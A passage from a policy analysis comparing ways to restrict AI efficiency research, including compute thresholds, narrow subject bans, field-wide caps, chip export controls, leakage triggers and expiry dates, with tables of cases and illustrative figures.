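Lawmakers could also cover anyone who uses more than a set amount of compute for AI experiments. If cloud providers reported their large customers, this rule would reach a well-funded spinout without an official having to notice it first. Like a compute budget, it would also cover research by AI agents, which *The Closing Window* (2026) predicts will make restrictions on human researchers far less effective.

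The threshold could be set at very different levels. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, only four of which set compute thresholds. Under the MIRI draft, monitoring would start for clusters above 16 H100s. Regulation would start at computing speeds equal to about 100 H100s under Miotti's proposal and about 1,000 under Aguirre's. At $2 per chip-hour, using clusters of these sizes for a year would cost about $280,000, $1.8 million and $17.5 million. The highest threshold would exempt almost every university group but still cover a spinout with a few hundred million dollars.

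Groups below the threshold could still matter, because research speed probably rises more slowly than compute. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models how long AI agreements can hold, assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research. Suppose 100 start-ups each use just under 1,000 chips. Together they have 7% as many research chips as the example developer with 1.4 million. If they shared their results and worked like a single laboratory, they would progress about 27% as fast under the same assumption.

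A compute test would also cover organisations that have little to do with frontier AI. A drug company may run thousands of chips, and inspectors would have to work out how many of them it used to improve training methods.

### A short list of subjects for everyone

Some research could undermine a compute cap even if no covered developer used it. The clearest example is decentralised training, which would let people combine many small clusters that inspectors don't monitor. A rule on transfer to licensed developers can't prevent this, because people who use the method this way don't intend to get a licence. Lawmakers could ban research on a few such subjects for everyone and keep the broader rule for listed developers.

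The list of restricted subjects would have to stay short and name recognisable techniques. For example, an inspector can often tell from code whether it coordinates training between distant clusters. An entry such as "methods that greatly reduce training compute" would require the same guesswork as a general research ban and bring back most of the constitutional problems. Even with a short list, people outside the listed companies could no longer ignore the rule.

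Scientists have accepted narrow limits before. Scher and colleagues cite the 1975 Asilomar conference, which produced voluntary guidelines against certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. They suggest that governments could start by targeting the funding and publication of restricted AI research, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs.

Limits on publication can hinder public scrutiny of AI, though. In the LessWrong discussion of Plan A, one reader wanted penalties for passing new AI knowledge from one researcher to another. Someone replying on behalf of the AI Futures Project objected that this would probably make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and companies' safety cases. A ban on publishing decentralised training methods would hinder scrutiny less than a ban on publishing about training in general.

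### A limit on the whole field

Calero thinks a field-wide cap may be needed alongside company caps. It would directly address relocation. If a rule binds only listed developers, a spinout can hire their staff and rent the chips they no longer need. The staff could still move under a field-wide cap, but their new employer would need a share of the same limited total.

Suppose American organisations use three million chips for AI research, and the government allows one million. If the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, as in *Agreements Have a Clock*, it would fall to 58% of its former level, whichever organisations did the research. The government could auction permits, but the largest developers would probably buy most of them. It could give every group 16 chips free, but if 10,000 groups claimed them, they would use 160,000 chips, or 16% of the million allowed.

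Calero considers tradable permits less suitable for AI than for carbon emissions. A tonne of carbon does the same harm wherever someone emits it, but an operation used for frontier research is not interchangeable with one used at a start-up. The government could require more permits for frontier work, but it would then have to judge projects by subject again. A field-wide cap loses most of the simplicity of an actor-based rule because officials would have to meter research everywhere.

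### Lowering the licence threshold

As training becomes more efficient, a fixed licence threshold lets unlicensed developers build more capable models. Officials could lower the threshold on a published schedule. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would fall to 10²², about what 16 H100s can perform in a week, after 8.4 years if officials divided it by three every year, or after four years if they had to divide it by ten.

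Each reduction in the threshold would add developers to the list, though a developer with several models would need only one licence. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 81 models would exceed 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028 and 165 would exceed 10²⁵, so a tenfold reduction would roughly double the number of models covered.

Officials would also need power to change the threshold quickly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points to the European Union's AI Act, under which the European Commission can update compute thresholds without full approval by the European Parliament. In California, by contrast, the legislature has to pass a new statute.

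A lower threshold may still miss the risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes rapidly. For example, counting only training compute leaves out the long computation that models like o1 do before answering. Regularly testing models just below the threshold would at least show whether it was still at the right level.

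### Controlling chips instead of research

Some readers of Plan A would rather restrict the supply of chips than restrict research. One of them calls this "Plan A*" and guesses that it could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. Its supporters argue that governments are better at controlling physical objects than ideas. The supply chain also depends on a few companies. According to Scher and colleagues, ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors.

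Chip limits would slow large experiments at start-ups and foreign laboratories as well as at listed developers. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that the world's AI compute doubles every six months and that research capacity therefore doubles every year. If governments stopped that growth for three years, research capacity would be an eighth of what it would otherwise have been. But small experiments would continue, because the world already has far more chips than they need.

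Chips also get through existing controls. Fist and colleagues estimate that the United States and its allies can produce 50 to 100 times as much AI compute as China, but that American companies have only about ten times as much available. They blame the difference on approved sales, smuggling, weak enforcement at chip factories and cloud rentals. The White House says that the Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips it rented through cloud services in Thailand.

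The AI Futures Project worries instead that if the world gave up most of its chips, a secret project with 100,000 of them would have a much larger advantage. After a decade of hidden research, that project might also have methods 10 to 100 times as efficient. Plan A therefore allows the number of chips to grow and tries to slow improvements in methods. Calero rejects limits on building chip factories because they would do overwhelming collateral damage and be much less targeted at what creates the risk. Chip controls are simpler to inspect than any research rule, but they are the bluntest of these options and make more sense as a support for a research limit than as a replacement.

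### Five cases under four rules

The table compares two pure rules with two combinations, all under American law. The actor-based rule bans model research at listed developers, and the content-based rule bans efficiency research by anyone. The first combination adds to the list anyone who uses more than 1,000 H100s for AI research. The second adds a ban on decentralised training that applies to everyone.

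| Case | Actor-based rule | Content-based rule | List plus compute test | List plus short subject ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University group testing an optimiser on 8 GPUs | Free, unless a listed developer funds it | Bound | Free, unless a listed developer funds it | Free, unless funded by a listed developer or working on decentralised training |
| Spinout improving data filters on 34,000 chips | Free until it needs a licence | Bound | Bound | Free until it needs a licence |
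| Listed developer's product team making answers cheaper | Bound if it changes the model | Bound if the method also makes training cheaper | Bound if it changes the model | Bound if it changes the model |
| Foreign laboratory releasing open-weight models | Free | Free at home | Free, unless the law covers large rentals from American cloud providers | Free at home |
| Independent programmer refining Muon on rented chips | Free | Bound, but very hard to find | Free | Free, unless the work is on decentralised training |
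| **What an inspector must judge** | Who employs and funds the researchers; what counts as model research | The subject of every project | The same as for the actor-based rule, plus how many chips each large user devotes to AI research | The same as for the actor-based rule, plus whether anyone is working on the banned subject |
| **What escapes** | Outside research of any size | Hidden experiments; foreign research | Small experiments; most foreign research | Most outside research; hidden work on the banned subject |

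The compute test improves the list the most, because it covers spinouts without requiring inspections of universities or individual programmers. In the earlier example, with an outside share of 30% and relocation of 20%, progress continued at 44% of its original rate. If the test stopped half of the relocated research and a third of the research outsiders were already doing, that rate would fall to 27%, and a tenfold gain would take 7.8 years instead of 4.8. Those fractions are guesses, and they would be lower to the extent that the research needs few chips.

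The ban on decentralised training would barely slow ordinary efficiency research. It is meant to keep large training runs where inspectors can find them, so it could be a useful addition to the compute test. Neither combination does much about the foreign laboratory. American lawmakers can restrict the laboratory's access to chips and stop listed developers from using its methods, but only its own government can easily stop its research.

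### Starting narrow and widening later

Lawmakers could start with the listed developers and add other limits if too much research escaped the rules. Calero sees a case for introducing a weak slowdown early, when it is easier to accept, and strengthening it as evidence arrives. Scher and colleagues outline a gradual path to their treaty, with voluntary transparency first, followed by confidential disclosures and tests of inspection methods before any ban.

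If a start-up publishes a better training method before the rule covers it, the method will stay public even if the rule is later widened. A reasonable compromise would be to require all large users of research compute to report their use from the first day, while restricting only the listed developers. Officials would then know whom a wider rule would cover and could apply it within weeks.

They should also decide in advance what would justify widening it. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* proposes this kind of "if-then" arrangement for automated research, in which crossing a threshold leads to a shift of resources away from the riskiest work. For leakage, the thresholds might look like this:

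| Sign of leakage | Illustrative trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Compute that outsiders need to reach a fixed test score | Falls by more than half in each of two years | Lower the licence threshold |
| Share of research chips at unlisted organisations | Exceeds 10% | Apply the compute test |
| Staff leaving listed developers for unlisted efficiency start-ups | More than 5% in a year | Consider designating the start-ups |
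| Best model from an unlisted American developer | Matches the best licensed model | Impose a field-wide cap or end the rule |

The first sign is the most direct but the hardest to measure. Published estimates of yearly efficiency gains range from 1.6-fold to 60-fold, so an agency that switched between methods could find almost any trend. The agency should run the same test every year, at more than one model size, and replace the test questions before developers learn to train for them. Staff moves and chip use are easier to count, but they measure effort rather than results.

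Calero suggests automatic circuit-breakers because officials may decide too slowly, but a measurement error could then trigger a serious restriction. Lawmakers could let the circuit-breaker widen the rule for 90 days while the agency checked the evidence. They should also require the agency to consider repeal, because if outsiders were improving methods almost as fast as the whole field had before the rule, it would burden listed developers while barely delaying progress.

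### Powers that outlast their reason

Governments often keep temporary powers much longer than planned. The American statute behind export controls on civilian goods with military uses lapsed in August 2001. Presidents kept the controls in force under a declared emergency, which they renewed every year until Congress passed a new law in 2018. Calero acknowledges a similar objection to preparing AI restrictions early, which is that officials with a new "hammer" may use it even when another tool would work better.

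Incumbent companies could also benefit. Fist and colleagues warn against a new regulatory apparatus that someone could misuse to concentrate power in a few firms. Listed developers would have a strong reason to ask for a wider rule, since it would restrict their challengers, and they could present the request as a safety concern.

Expiry dates help only if renewal is difficult. The FRONTIER Act would require the government to send Congress each emergency order and a report every six months, but an official who can keep renewing a 90-day order may not need its approval. The MIRI treaty has no end date. Its members would review it every three years, but the United States or China could block any relaxation. A domestic rule on efficiency research could instead expire after three years unless Congress voted to renew it, and each designation could end after one year unless the agency produced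 new evidence. Courts should be able to hear appeals throughout.

A fixed end date risks a sudden jump in efficiency when the rule expires. Calero warns that progress can rebound after a temporary slowdown, because better methods and chips have accumulated in the meantime. If listed developers had to freeze their methods for three years while outsiders improved theirs 1.6-fold a year, the listed developers could adopt a fourfold gain on the day the rule expired. Lawmakers could soften the jump by permitting methods in order of publication, with the first year's allowed at expiry, the second year's six months later, and the third year's six months after that.
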